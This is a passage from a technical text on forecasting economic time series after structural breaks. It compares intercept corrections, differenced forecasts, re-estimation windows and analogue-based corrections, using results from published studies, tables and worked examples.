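- The unadjusted forecast is the average of all the data so far, including the new observations. It is therefore recursive re-estimation with no allowance for a break.
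- The corrected forecast adds the average error since the break began to the pre-break mean.
- The differenced forecast assumes no change from the latest outcome.
- The fitted-curve forecast uses estimates of how far and how fast the mean will rise.

One period into the break, the corrected, differenced and fitted-curve forecasts all equal the latest outcome, because one observation is not enough to estimate how the break will develop. Their MSFE for the next period is 0.0420, compared with 0.1176 for the unadjusted forecast. Of the 0.0420, 0.02 is noise and the rest is squared bias, because the mean rises by another 0.15 before the next outcome.

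The formulas that Castle and colleagues derive give the first two rows of the table, and the same reasoning gives the other two.

| Period of the break | Unadjusted | Corrected by the average error | Differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.118 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Third | 0.209 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| Fourth | 0.303 | 0.066 | 0.030 |
| Fifth | 0.391 | 0.077 | 0.027 |

The fitted curve has no such simple formula. In 10,000 simulated samples it was more accurate than the averaged correction from the third period on, and about as accurate as the differenced forecast up to the fifth.

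The averaged correction gets worse because it mixes the latest error with earlier ones from when the mean had moved less. After a one-off jump, averaging four errors was better than using only the last one. Here, averaging would take about 46 periods to overtake the differenced forecast.

Because this model has only an intercept, the middle column also gives the accuracy of a forecaster who knows the break date and re-estimates on post-break data alone. Discarding the old data gives much more accurate forecasts than averaging over all of it, but while the mean is still moving, using only the latest observation is even more accurate.

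Castle and colleagues note that the corrections would beat the unadjusted forecast even if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is larger than the first step of the break. A forecaster can gain by reacting to a small error if it is the start of a larger shift. But the forecaster in the simulation knows that a break has begun, which a real forecaster would often have to guess.

### A break in the predictors

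Re-estimation forecasts better when the break is elsewhere in the economy and changes how the predictors move together. Suppose y equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and the two predictors have always been almost identical. The true slopes, 1 and 1, then fit the data about as well as slopes of 3 and −1, because both pairs give a forecast of 4 when x₁ and x₂ are 2. If x₂ falls to 0 while x₁ stays at 2, the equation for y has not changed, but the wrong slopes give a forecast of 6 instead of 2.

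Castle and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 observations and two predictors whose correlation changed at the forecast origin. They made ten one-step forecasts with the old coefficients and with coefficients re-estimated every period on either all the data or a rolling window. When the correlation fell from 0.99 to almost zero, every kind of re-estimation forecast better than the old coefficients after two periods.

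The gain comes quickly because one observation in which the predictors differ can contain more information than all the earlier ones. In a numerical example that Castle and colleagues give, a single new observation is ten times as informative about the poorly estimated combination of slopes as the previous 50 together. Estimation error initially adds about 10 times the noise variance to the MSFE. One period later it still adds about that much if the forecaster keeps the old coefficients, but only 0.9 times the noise variance if the forecaster re-estimates. (Castle and colleagues print 0.5, apparently an arithmetic slip, since their formula gives 0.91.)

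The results depend on the direction of the change in correlation. When the correlation rose from almost zero to 0.99, re-estimation made little difference and short rolling windows made forecasts considerably worse. Dropping one of the two predictors did not solve the problem either if both had a clear effect on y.

The simulation did not include an intercept correction, but one would not have helped. The errors come from the slopes and change sign with the predictors, so the latest error is a poor predictor of the next one, and adding it to the forecast would mostly add noise.

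### UK money demand after the 1984 Banking Act

The Banking Act of 1984 let banks pay interest on checking accounts and required them to report interest payments to the tax authority. Savers who had never declared their interest now had a reason to move money into checking accounts. Because these accounts had not paid interest before, the newly reported interest would not make the savers' earlier tax returns look suspicious. These transfers caused the sudden growth in M1 that the four-variable model missed.

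Re-estimating that model changed it as theory predicts for equilibrium-correction models. In data from before the Act, about 10 percent of any gap between real M1 and its long-run level closed each quarter. With data up to mid-1989, the estimate fell to 5 percent, and it moved closer to zero as Castle and colleagues added quarters. The estimated long-run effect of interest rates also drifted, although, in their account, people's response to the cost of holding money had not changed. The re-estimated equation tracked money growth better but had lost much of its long-run relationship.

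Castle and colleagues compared three versions of the model. They re-estimated each one every quarter on a growing sample and forecast the next eight quarters.

The baseline version measured the cost of holding money by a market interest rate, as before the Act. Another version added an intercept correction, estimated from the first two quarters of 1985, to bring its forecasts of money growth back in line with the data.

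The learning version subtracted the new interest rate on deposits from the market rate, but only in proportion to how many people had learned about it. This proportion followed the curve

w = 1/(1 + e^(α − βk))

where k is 1 in the third quarter of 1984 and goes up by 1 each quarter. With estimates from the whole sample (α = 3.16 and β = 0.74), w is 8 percent in the first quarter, 45 percent in the fourth and 94 percent in the eighth.

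A forecaster at the time would have had only a few points to estimate the curve from. In the first quarter of 1985 the estimates were absurd, at 85.8 and 28.9, so Castle and colleagues set w to zero for the first three quarters. From the second quarter of 1985, less than a year after the change, the estimates were plausible. The learning version then had a root MSFE 55 percent lower than the baseline.

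The intercept correction was even better at first, improving the forecasts immediately, and the learning version overtook it only after three quarters. The learning version started slowly partly because it also had to forecast its own adjusted interest rate. That rate had just fallen sharply, and the model was still using mostly pre-break data.

The 55 percent gain is relative to a model that was re-estimated every quarter without any term for the break, so re-estimation alone did badly here. The comparison does not show how estimating on post-break data alone or on a rolling window would have done. The learning version also benefited from hindsight, because its curve came from research on money demand published in the early 1990s. The intercept correction needed only the model's recent errors.

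American money demand is a possible analogue. Castle and colleagues report that an earlier study estimated its α at 5.0 and β at 1.2, which gives a w of 2 percent in the first quarter, 45 percent in the fourth and 99 percent in the eighth. This curve would have been a good guide to the speed of learning in Britain, and better than the estimates available in early 1985. But the American estimates appeared in 1991, too late for a forecaster to use, and Castle and colleagues did not test them as a correction.

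### Forecasting from differences

Hendry has long argued that differenced models are hard to beat after a location shift. These models need no estimate of the break's size, date or cause. Castle and colleagues cite his earlier finding that differencing worked well for UK M1 after 1984, even without knowledge of the new interest rate.

A forecaster can difference the data before estimating, as in the model that did well on UK wages, prices and unemployment after 1979, or difference an equilibrium-correction model after estimating it. For a growing series, differencing after estimation gives

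forecast growth = latest growth + α × latest change in the gap

where the gap is the distance between a series and its long-run level, and α is the estimated adjustment coefficient. Suppose normal growth was 2 percent a quarter and α is −0.5. Normal growth then falls to 0, the series grows by 0.3 percent because of noise, and the gap widens from 0 to 0.4. The old model forecasts 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 percent. The differenced model forecasts 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 percent, and the best possible forecast is −0.2.

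Castle and colleagues explain in their 2016 overview that the latest growth rate replaces the estimated average growth rate, and last quarter's gap replaces the estimated equilibrium. Both replacements are noisy, but they catch up with a shift after a period or two.

The overview compares the method to insurance because this noise makes forecasts less accurate in normal times, but the correction improves them after a break. It also warns that intercept corrections can make forecasts worse if the economy switches between regimes and the model already allows for the switch.

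Differencing and correcting by the latest error can give the same one-step forecast, so evidence for one often counts as evidence for the other. At longer horizons, noise in the latest growth rate accumulates because the forecaster adds that rate to the level again in every future quarter.

### Contests across many series

A single episode such as the Banking Act can favour one method by luck. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, used 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series. They forecast each one a quarter ahead with a regression on its own previous value. They compared several methods that gave more weight to recent data against a benchmark of recursive estimation on all the data.

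One rival method, monitoring, used all the data until a test found a break. The test was adjusted for being repeated every quarter. After a break, the method combined the full-sample forecast with a forecast from post-break data, and the weight on the post-break forecast rose steadily over 40 quarters. The next table gives each method's root MSFE divided by the benchmark's, averaged over the series. Figures below 1 mean that the method was more accurate than the benchmark.

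| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for breaks | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rolling, 40 quarters | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rolling, 60 quarters | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Average over all windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weights fading by 5% a quarter | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
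| Weights fading by 10–30% a quarter | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

Averaging over windows was the most accurate method for the UK, where it reduced the root MSFE by 8 to 10 percent on average. The gain for UK GDP in 1992–99 was 40 percent. For the United States, the gains were small or negative until the last period. The difference is probably due to the number of breaks, since a test on the full sample detected them in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones.

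Monitoring barely improved the average forecast, but for British series it was never more than 5 percent worse than the benchmark. The 40-quarter rolling window was up to 53 percent worse. Fast-fading weights were the riskiest. They reduced the root MSFE for one British money series by 99 percent, but for one American series they multiplied it by almost 16.

In Eklund and colleagues' simulations of a single shift in the intercept, averaging over windows raised the root MSFE by 1 percent when there was no break and reduced it by 27 percent for the largest break. A 20-period rolling window raised it by 9 percent without a break and reduced it by 42 percent for the largest one. Averaging is therefore a sensible default for a forecaster who doubts that a break has happened, and a short window suits one who is fairly sure.

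In later work on the same 97 American series, researchers used each series' past forecast errors to set how fast its weights faded. The benchmark for forecasts from 1992 to 2008 was again a regression on the previous value. The tuned weights had a significantly lower MSFE than the benchmark for 22 series and a significantly higher one for 4. Weights that faded at a fixed 10 percent a quarter were significantly better for 22 series but worse for 31. The median gain from tuning was only 2 percent, and the largest gains were for interest-rate spreads and some price indices.

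These contests are a limited guide for a forecaster choosing between correction and re-estimation, because none of the methods tested was an intercept correction. The contests also used revised data, tested forecasts one quarter ahead, and ended before the worst of the financial crisis. Eklund and colleagues deliberately left out differenced models because they were interested in forecasters who have a definite view of the model and want to keep its explanatory variables.

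### Leaving the pandemic out of the estimation

In 2020 the usual advice to give recent data more weight could have been disastrous. Least squares gives most influence to extreme values of a predictor, because each observation counts in proportion to the square of its distance from the average. Suppose 100 ordinary quarters, with a variance of 1, show that half of any deviation in growth carries over into the next quarter. Then growth falls 9 below its average in one quarter and is 8 above it in the next. That one pair of quarters gets 45 percent of the weight in the new estimate of the slope:

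(100 × 0.5 − 9 × 8) / (100 + 81) = −0.12

The re-estimated model forecasts a slightly bad quarter after a good one. Estimates from real data have changed just as much. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) fits a vector autoregression, in which each series depends on the past values of all the series, to US employment and purchases of durable goods. Adding ten months of pandemic data to a sample that began in 1960 completely changed the estimated responses to an employment shock.

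Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song's *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020) uses a larger model of this kind, with eleven monthly and quarterly US series. It compares forecasts from two sets of coefficients, both applied to the latest data. Coefficients estimated up to the end of 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than coefficients re-estimated with the pandemic months. However, Schorfheide and Song made that judgement in July 2020, before most of the outcomes were known.

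The 2024 journal version reports a longer record for a model estimated without the crisis months. The model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020, then did about as well as the median in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. That is a good result for a model with no special treatment of the pandemic, but comparing it with professional judgement does not measure the effect of leaving out the crisis months.

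Old coefficients can also make a model forecast a recovery that follows the old pattern. In July 2020 Schorfheide and Song's model implied a long-lasting fall in activity, because shocks to the level of output tended to persist in the earlier data. Like the forecast based on the 2008 analogue, this was too pessimistic, as US GDP was back at its pre-pandemic level by early 2021.

According to *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020), Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri treated the pandemic as a period of much larger shocks, so the extreme months had very little influence on the coefficients. In practice this is close to dropping those months, but Lenza and Primiceri warned that a forecaster who simply drops them will greatly underestimate uncertainty. A model estimated only on noise with a standard deviation of 1 will give a fall of 9 practically no chance.

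*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) accepts that the old coefficients forecast better soon after the shock, but argues that keeping them "cannot be a sustained solution". It instead regresses each series on measures of the pandemic, such as hospital admissions and deaths, and estimates the model on the residuals. The drawback, according to *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock*, is that removing the pandemic's effects beforehand rules out any feedback from the economy to the spread of the virus.

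### Airbnb bookings, 2020 to 2021

Katz (2026) used Airbnb data to study forecasting during a break in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*. The paper forecast two sets of shares, each adding up to one, that show how many months ahead customers booked and how long they stayed. In March 2020 bookings moved sharply towards shorter lead times. The share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in mid-2020 and then partly fell back.

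Katz, who works at Airbnb, compared three versions of a model, re-estimating each one every month from July 2020 to January 2021. One had no term for the break, one included a lasting step change in March 2020, and one let the shift build up gradually at an estimated speed.

The table gives the average distance between forecast and actual shares, measured on their ratios, and the percentage of outcomes that fell inside the 80 percent intervals.

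| Series and horizon | No break term | Step | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times, 1 month | 1.21 / 54% | 0.93 / 66% | 0.92 / 80% |
| Lead times, 3 months | 1.20 / 39% | 0.91 / 58% | 0.95 / 75% |
| Lead times, 6 months | 1.07 / 44% | 0.66 / 56% | 0.77 / 75% |
| Stay lengths, 1 month | 0.34 / 67% | 0.21 / 83% | 0.25 / 86% |
| Stay lengths, 3 months | 0.46 / 71% | 0.34 / 81% | 0.34 / 81% |
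| Stay lengths, 6 months | 0.44 / 81% | 0.39 / 80% | 0.45 / 78% |

Re-estimating without a break term was clearly worse than including a step, which reduced the distance by 23 percent for lead times and 38 percent for stay lengths one month ahead. The gradual version was never much more accurate than the step, and it was less accurate for lead times six months ahead. It did have better intervals. The step version's were much too narrow for lead times because it modelled the whole shift as happening at once.

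For stay lengths, where part of the shift reversed, the gradual version's intervals were no longer better than the step version's, and the step version was more accurate at one and six months. Similarly, in a simulation by Katz where 80 percent of a shift later reversed, the gradual model's 80 percent intervals for the average shares contained the true values 73 percent of the time.

Katz also tried re-estimating more of the lead-time model by letting every share respond to the past values of every other share, which added 144 coefficients. One month ahead, the distance rose from 0.92 to 1.46 and the intervals' coverage fell from 80 to 45 percent. With so few months of data after a break, estimating the size of the shift helped, but estimating many new slopes did not.

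The test covers one company and a break with a known date. It includes 28 forecasts of lead times one month ahead but only 8 six months ahead, so the results at the longest horizon are the least certain.

### Results by time since the break, type of break and horizon

The methods that forecast best shortly after a break often don't forecast best later. Kapetanios, Price and Stone (2015), in *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks*, found that shortly after the 2008 crash it was best to ignore almost all data more than three years old. By 2015 it was better to use a longer history again. The table sorts the comparisons by time since the break.

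| Time since the break | Type of break | Horizon | Most accurate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 periods | Mean still rising | 1 period | Differenced forecast, with the fitted curve about equal | Castle and colleagues, simulation |
| From 2 periods | Predictors stop moving together | 1 period | Re-estimation | Castle and colleagues, simulation |
| First three quarters of corrected forecasts | New law raises money demand | Up to 8 quarters | Intercept correction | Castle and colleagues, UK M1 |
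| Later quarters | New law raises money demand | Up to 8 quarters | Model of gradual learning | Castle and colleagues, UK M1 |
| First months | Extreme shock, mostly temporary | Short | Coefficients from before the shock | Schorfheide and Song |
| 4 to 10 months | Lasting move to shorter lead times | 1 month | Step or gradual shift | Katz |
| 4 to 10 months | Lasting move to shorter lead times | 6 months | Step | Katz |
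| Unknown | Mixed, many UK series | 1 quarter | Average over windows | Eklund and colleagues |

None of these studies tests an analogue correction. Castle and colleagues test corrections based on the model's own errors, Katz estimates the shift from post-break data, and the others change how much weight past observations get. The closest to a direct test is still the study by Foroni and her co-authors, in which the 2008 analogue beat similarity weighting by 0.4 points on average for one quarter of US growth.

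The simulation of a gradual break can be used to calculate how close an analogue would have to be to beat the differenced forecast. If the forecaster takes a past episode with the same amount of noise and adds that episode's error at the matching point to the pre-break mean, the MSFE is 0.02 plus the squared difference between the past and present effects. The MSFE of the differenced forecast is 0.02 plus the square of the latest change in the mean. The analogue is therefore more accurate if its effect differs from the present one by less than the size of that change.

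In the second period of the break, the effect is 0.33 and the latest step is 0.15, so the past effect would have to be within 45 percent of the present one. By the fifth period, the effect is 0.63 and the step is only 0.08, so the past effect would have to be within 13 percent.

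## Combining the analogy with new data and withdrawing it

An analogue correction, taken from a past episode, is most useful before any post-break data exist. As the model's own errors come in, the forecaster can gradually replace it with a correction based on those errors.

### How much weight to give the new errors

Let a be the effect in the past episode, which serves as a first guess at the present shift δ. The variance v is the squared distance that the forecaster expects, on average, between a and δ. Since the break, the uncorrected model has made m errors, each containing noise with variance s. Their average ē is therefore an estimate of δ with variance s/m. The forecaster can mix the two estimates:

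correction = w·ē + (1 − w)·a

If their mistakes are independent, the expected squared mistake in the mix is

w²·s/m + (1 − w)²·v

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to w is zero, that is, when w·s/m = (1 − w)·v. Solving for w gives the weight on the new errors:

w = v / (v + s/m)

If v and s are both 1, the weight is 0 before any data, 0.5 after one error and 0.8 after four. The formula equals m/(m + s/v), so the analogue counts for as much as s/v observations, which is one observation when v equals s and four when v is a quarter of s. The earlier hedge of adding half of the latest error is the same rule with a = 0 and v = s.

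Suppose that in the running example the past effect was −1.5, half the true shift, and that v is 1. The first forecast is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the first outcome is −1.8, the uncorrected model's error is −3.8. The new correction is −2.65, halfway between −3.8 and −1.5, and the next forecast is −0.65. If the next outcome is 0.1, the average of the two errors is −2.85, and it gets a weight of two-thirds. The correction becomes −2.4 and the forecast −0.4.

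The formula has to use the errors of the uncorrected model. The published forecast for the first period was 0.5, so its error was −2.3. Using that error would give a correction of −1.9, which is too small because the published forecast already included part of the shift.

The table gives averages over all possible noise, for a true shift of −3.

| Errors seen | Weight on errors | Average forecast | MSFE, mixed | MSFE, analogue only | MSFE, errors only |
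|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.81 | 3.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.50 | 1.47 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.70 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.89 | −0.83 | 1.13 | 3.25 | 1.13 |

Nearly all the benefit of the analogue comes before the first forecast error is observed. After that, combining the analogue with the errors beats using the errors alone only if (δ − a)² is below 2v + s/m. In this example (δ − a)² is 2.25, so the advantage ends after four errors.

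Choosing v is the hard part. If the forecaster has J similar donor episodes whose effects have variance τ², then v is τ² + (τ² + σ²)/J, by the same reasoning as for averages of donors. If there is only one donor and the forecaster measures its effect from one noisy error, v is at least σ², even when the two shifts are identical.

A forecaster who trusts the analogue too much will abandon it too slowly. With v at 0.25 in the running example, the analogue still has half the weight after four errors, and the MSFE is 1.63 instead of 1.25. The forecaster can detect this mistake by checking the distance between ē and a, which should rarely exceed twice √(v + s/m) if v is right. In this example, that limit is 1.41 and the average distance is 1.5, which is a good reason to raise v or drop the analogue.

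If the effect changes with the horizon, the forecaster can keep the shape of the past effects and update only their size. Suppose the past effects were −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the forecaster expects the present ones to be the same size, with a standard deviation of 50 percent. If the noise has variance 1, the first error gets a weight of 0.25 × 9/(0.25 × 9 + 1), or 0.69. A first error of −4.5 is 1.5 times the first past effect, so the remaining effects should be about 1 + 0.69 × 0.5, or 1.35, times as large as in the past. This gives corrections of −2.7, −1.3 and 0.

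### Estimating the distribution of past breaks

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann use every break in a series' history, instead of choosing one episode, in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (working paper 2004, journal version 2006). They divide the series into regimes separated by breaks. In each regime, the series depends on its own previous value, with an intercept, a slope and a noise variance specific to that regime. They assume that the coefficients of all regimes are random draws from a common distribution, and they estimate its mean and spread from the regimes so far.

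The mean of that distribution plays the role of a, and its spread plays the role of v. After a new break, a matrix version of the weighting formula combines them with the new data. The method also allows for future breaks. It estimates the probability of a break in any month from the lengths of past regimes, then averages the forecast over the cases with and without a break.

Suppose the current regime implies an interest rate of 5 percent, past regimes average 3 percent, and the chance of a break is 2 percent a month. Ignoring the time the rate takes to adjust, the forecast for next month is 4.96 percent. The chance of at least one break within 60 months is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70 percent, so the forecast for 60 months ahead is 3.6 percent.

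Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann applied the method to monthly yields on three-month US Treasury bills. They estimated it on data from July 1947 to December 1997, found six breaks, and forecast each of the next 60 months using only those data. Forecast errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Root MSFE |
|---|---|
| Distribution of past breaks, new breaks possible | 1.36 |
| Latest regime only, no new break | 1.58 |
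| Rolling window of five years | 2.00 |
| Weights fading by 5% a month | 2.04 |
| All data | 2.06 |

About two-thirds of the gain over using all the data came from estimating the latest regime separately, and the rest from allowing for new breaks. The forecast intervals improved more. If the model is right, 10 percent of outcomes should fall in the outer tails of its forecasts. With no new breaks allowed, 35 percent did, compared with 18 percent for the full method. In 2001 and 2002, after interest rates had dropped sharply, 67 percent fell in the tails with no new breaks allowed, and none did with the full method.

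All 60 forecasts have the same origin, however, so the test covers only one path of interest rates. The average coefficients of past regimes imply a long-run rate of about 3.4 percent, compared with about 4.2 percent for the latest regime. Allowing for new breaks therefore probably pulled the forecasts down, and rates happened to fall. Seven regimes also give little information about how much regimes differ. When Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann set one of their starting assumptions too tightly, the estimated regimes bunched together.

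Bauwens and colleagues tested the method more widely, on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series, with forecasts from 1980 to 2011. It had the lowest root MSFE of all 15 methods for 8 of the quarterly series one quarter ahead, but for only 3 of them four quarters ahead. The best model with breaks was usually more accurate than the best one without, but mostly by less than 5 percent, and the average difference was not statistically significant. When they scored forecasts by the probability assigned to the actual outcome, models without breaks, mostly rolling windows, did best for about 80 percent of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones.

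Choosing one episode by hand can give a very different forecast from using them all. Suppose the average of a series was 2, then 0, then 4 and is now 2 again, and a new break is about to occur. A forecaster who picks the fall from 2 to 0 as the analogue forecasts 0. The forecast from the distribution of all four regimes stays at 2, their average. With a noise variance of 1, its 95 percent interval widens from about [0, 4] to about [−1.8, 5.8].

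The distribution includes episodes that the forecaster would have forgotten, but it doesn't account for the reason for the coming break. If a bank has just failed, the forecaster knows that the rise to 4 is irrelevant because it followed a boom, but the distribution still includes it. Wang and Eck similarly note that the donor method starts from a shock whose date is known, whereas the distribution method has to model when breaks arrive.

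The method also assumes that old regimes are as informative as recent ones. Bauwens and colleagues point out that a regime in the 2000s is then as likely to resemble one from the 1950s as one from the 1990s. They compared the method with a model by Gary Koop and Simon Potter that centres each new regime on the one just before it. On average across the quarterly series, neither was significantly more accurate.

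### Adding the effect of a policy change

Sometimes one break has already happened and the forecaster knows that another is coming. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) considers a finance minister who sees an unfavorable forecast and announces a tax cut. A differenced forecast has already adjusted to the earlier break, but it contains no tax variable, so the announcement doesn't change it. An economic model's forecasts change with the tax cut, but they are still wrong because of the earlier break.

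Their proposal uses the difference between two runs of the model:

combined forecast = robust forecast + (model forecast with the new policy − model forecast with the old policy)

The model's error from the earlier break is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference between them. In the running example, suppose the mean has already fallen to −1 and a tax cut will raise the next outcome by 0.8. The old model forecasts 2 without the tax cut and 2.8 with it, while the average outcome with the tax cut will be −0.2.

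| Forecast | Value | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with the tax cut | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Robust forecast | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Average of the two (pooling) | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Robust forecast plus the model's policy effect | −0.2 | 0 |

Pooling the two forecasts keeps half of each one's bias. Pooling makes sense when the forecasts estimate the same thing but make different errors, as when a forecaster averages over estimation windows or uses the weighting formula above. Here the tax cut and the earlier break are separate changes, so their effects have to be added. In this simple case, adding the model's latest error to its forecast that includes the tax cut also gives −0.2.

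The combined forecast is unbiased only if the earlier break did not change how the economy responds to policy. If it did, the model's estimate has to meet the same condition on sign and size as an analogue, so the effect of a past tax cut could replace that estimate.

However, the added effect must be one that has not yet occurred, because the latest outcome already contains any shift that has. If a forecaster adds the analogue's −1.5 to a robust forecast of −1 after the shift, the forecast becomes −2.5 and the average error is +1.5.

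*On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) tests an earlier version of the idea on UK consumer spending. Hendry and Mizon fitted a system of spending, income and inflation and treated it as the true economy. Their forecasting model left out inflation, so it failed after the first oil crisis. They then simulated a tax cut that raised income by 2.5 percent from the third quarter of 1974 and recalculated the data. The table gives the root MSFE in percentage points, calculated from the means and standard deviations of the errors.

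| Forecast of spending growth | First 4 quarters | All 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Model without inflation | 1.96 | 4.76 |
| Same model with an intercept correction | 1.93 | 2.55 |
| Differenced forecast | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| Differenced forecast plus the model's policy effect | 0.88 | 2.17 |

Adding the policy effect cut the root MSFE by two-thirds over four quarters. Over eight quarters it made the forecast slightly worse, because the differenced forecast had been too high without the tax cut, and the extra spending happened to offset that bias. The test also favoured the proposal, since the model without inflation responded to the tax cut almost exactly as the simulated economy did. Hendry and Mizon describe the paper as closer to an "existence theorem" than a practical manifesto, and they had no rule yet for when the method would work.

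### Publishing both forecasts

A correction is hard to judge later if the forecaster publishes only the corrected forecast. Wang and Eck's software returns the uncorrected forecast alongside the corrected ones. Forecasters should record any correction, and the reason for it, before the outcome is known. For a correction based on an analogue, they should also record the value of v, why they chose it, and what evidence would lead them to withdraw the correction.

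The published interval should be wider than the model's interval because the size of the effect is uncertain. The variance of the next outcome around the corrected forecast is s + (1 − w)·v. In the running example with v at 1, the 95 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 2.8 before any errors are observed, 2.4 after one and 2.1 after four. Noise alone would give 2.0. If the analogue is −1.5 and the true shift is −3, the wider interval contains the first outcome 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an interval based on noise alone.

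The five effects estimated from the ConocoPhillips donors have a variance of 6.0, which rises to 7.2 after allowing for the error in their average. The standard deviation is then 2.7 dollars. With only five donors, a 95 percent interval extends 2.8 standard deviations on each side of the forecast instead of two. The interval around the equal-weights forecast of 39.75 dollars runs from about 32.3 to 47.2 dollars and contains the actual price of 34.07. Three of the five donors come from the same month, so even this range may be too narrow.

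### When to end the correction

The weighting formula phases out the analogue but not the correction. As the weight on the post-break errors approaches 1, the correction approaches their average, which is right only while the shift lasts. Suppose the mean in the running example is −1 from period 101 to 104 and then returns to 2. The table shows the average forecast error with no correction, a fixed correction of −3, and the mixed correction that starts from −1.5.

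| Period | No correction | Fixed correction | Mixed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | −3 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 104 | −3 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 105 | 0 | +3 | +2.70 |
| 106 | 0 | +3 | +2.25 |
| 107 | 0 | +3 | +1.93 |
| 108 | 0 | +3 | +1.69 |

A correction left in place too long produces errors of the opposite sign to those it was meant to remove. The mixed correction shrinks slowly because its average still includes the four errors from before the recovery.

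One positive error is weak evidence against the correction, since even a perfect correction leaves about half the errors positive. A simple rule is to stop correcting when the uncorrected forecast has a lower total squared error over the last two periods than the corrected one. For a fixed correction of −3, this happens when the uncorrected errors in those periods average more than −1.5.

If the shift is still there, the rule ends the correction by mistake 1.7 percent of the time at each check, and at most 17 percent of the time over ten checks. Once two periods have passed since the shift ended, the rule correctly ends the correction 98 percent of the time. For a shift of one standard deviation and a correction of −1, the chance of ending the correction by mistake rises to 24 percent at each check, so the forecaster needs more periods.

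The two-period rule would have failed in 2020. The second-quarter miss was so large that the survey forecast of US growth had a lower total error over the second and third quarters with the 2008 correction than without it, even though the economy had already rebounded in the third. It is therefore worth adding a rule that a single very large error in the opposite direction to the correction also ends it. Applying that rule when the third-quarter figure came out in October 2020 would have reduced the fourth-quarter error from +4.6 to +1.9.

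A forecaster can also set an end date for the correction in advance, such as the horizon at which the donor's effect had faded, and extend it only if the uncorrected forecast's latest errors justify it. For a new law, the forecaster can instead drop the correction once there are enough post-break data to re-estimate the model with a term for the shift, since using both would count the shift twice.

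### Scoring the correction

Let e be the error of the uncorrected forecast and c the correction. The corrected error is e − c, so the correction lowers the squared error by

e² − (e − c)² = c·(2e − c)

If the uncorrected error is −3, a correction of −1.5 reduces the squared error by 6.75. If the uncorrected error is zero, the same correction increases the squared error by 2.25, because the shift it allowed for did not happen. The average reduction over all forecasts at the same horizon shows whether the corrections have made the forecasts more accurate.

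The average should include corrections that the forecaster ended early and those that had large errors. It should also use a data release chosen in advance, because revisions can reverse the ranking, as they did for the 2008 analogue's forecast of US growth in 2020.
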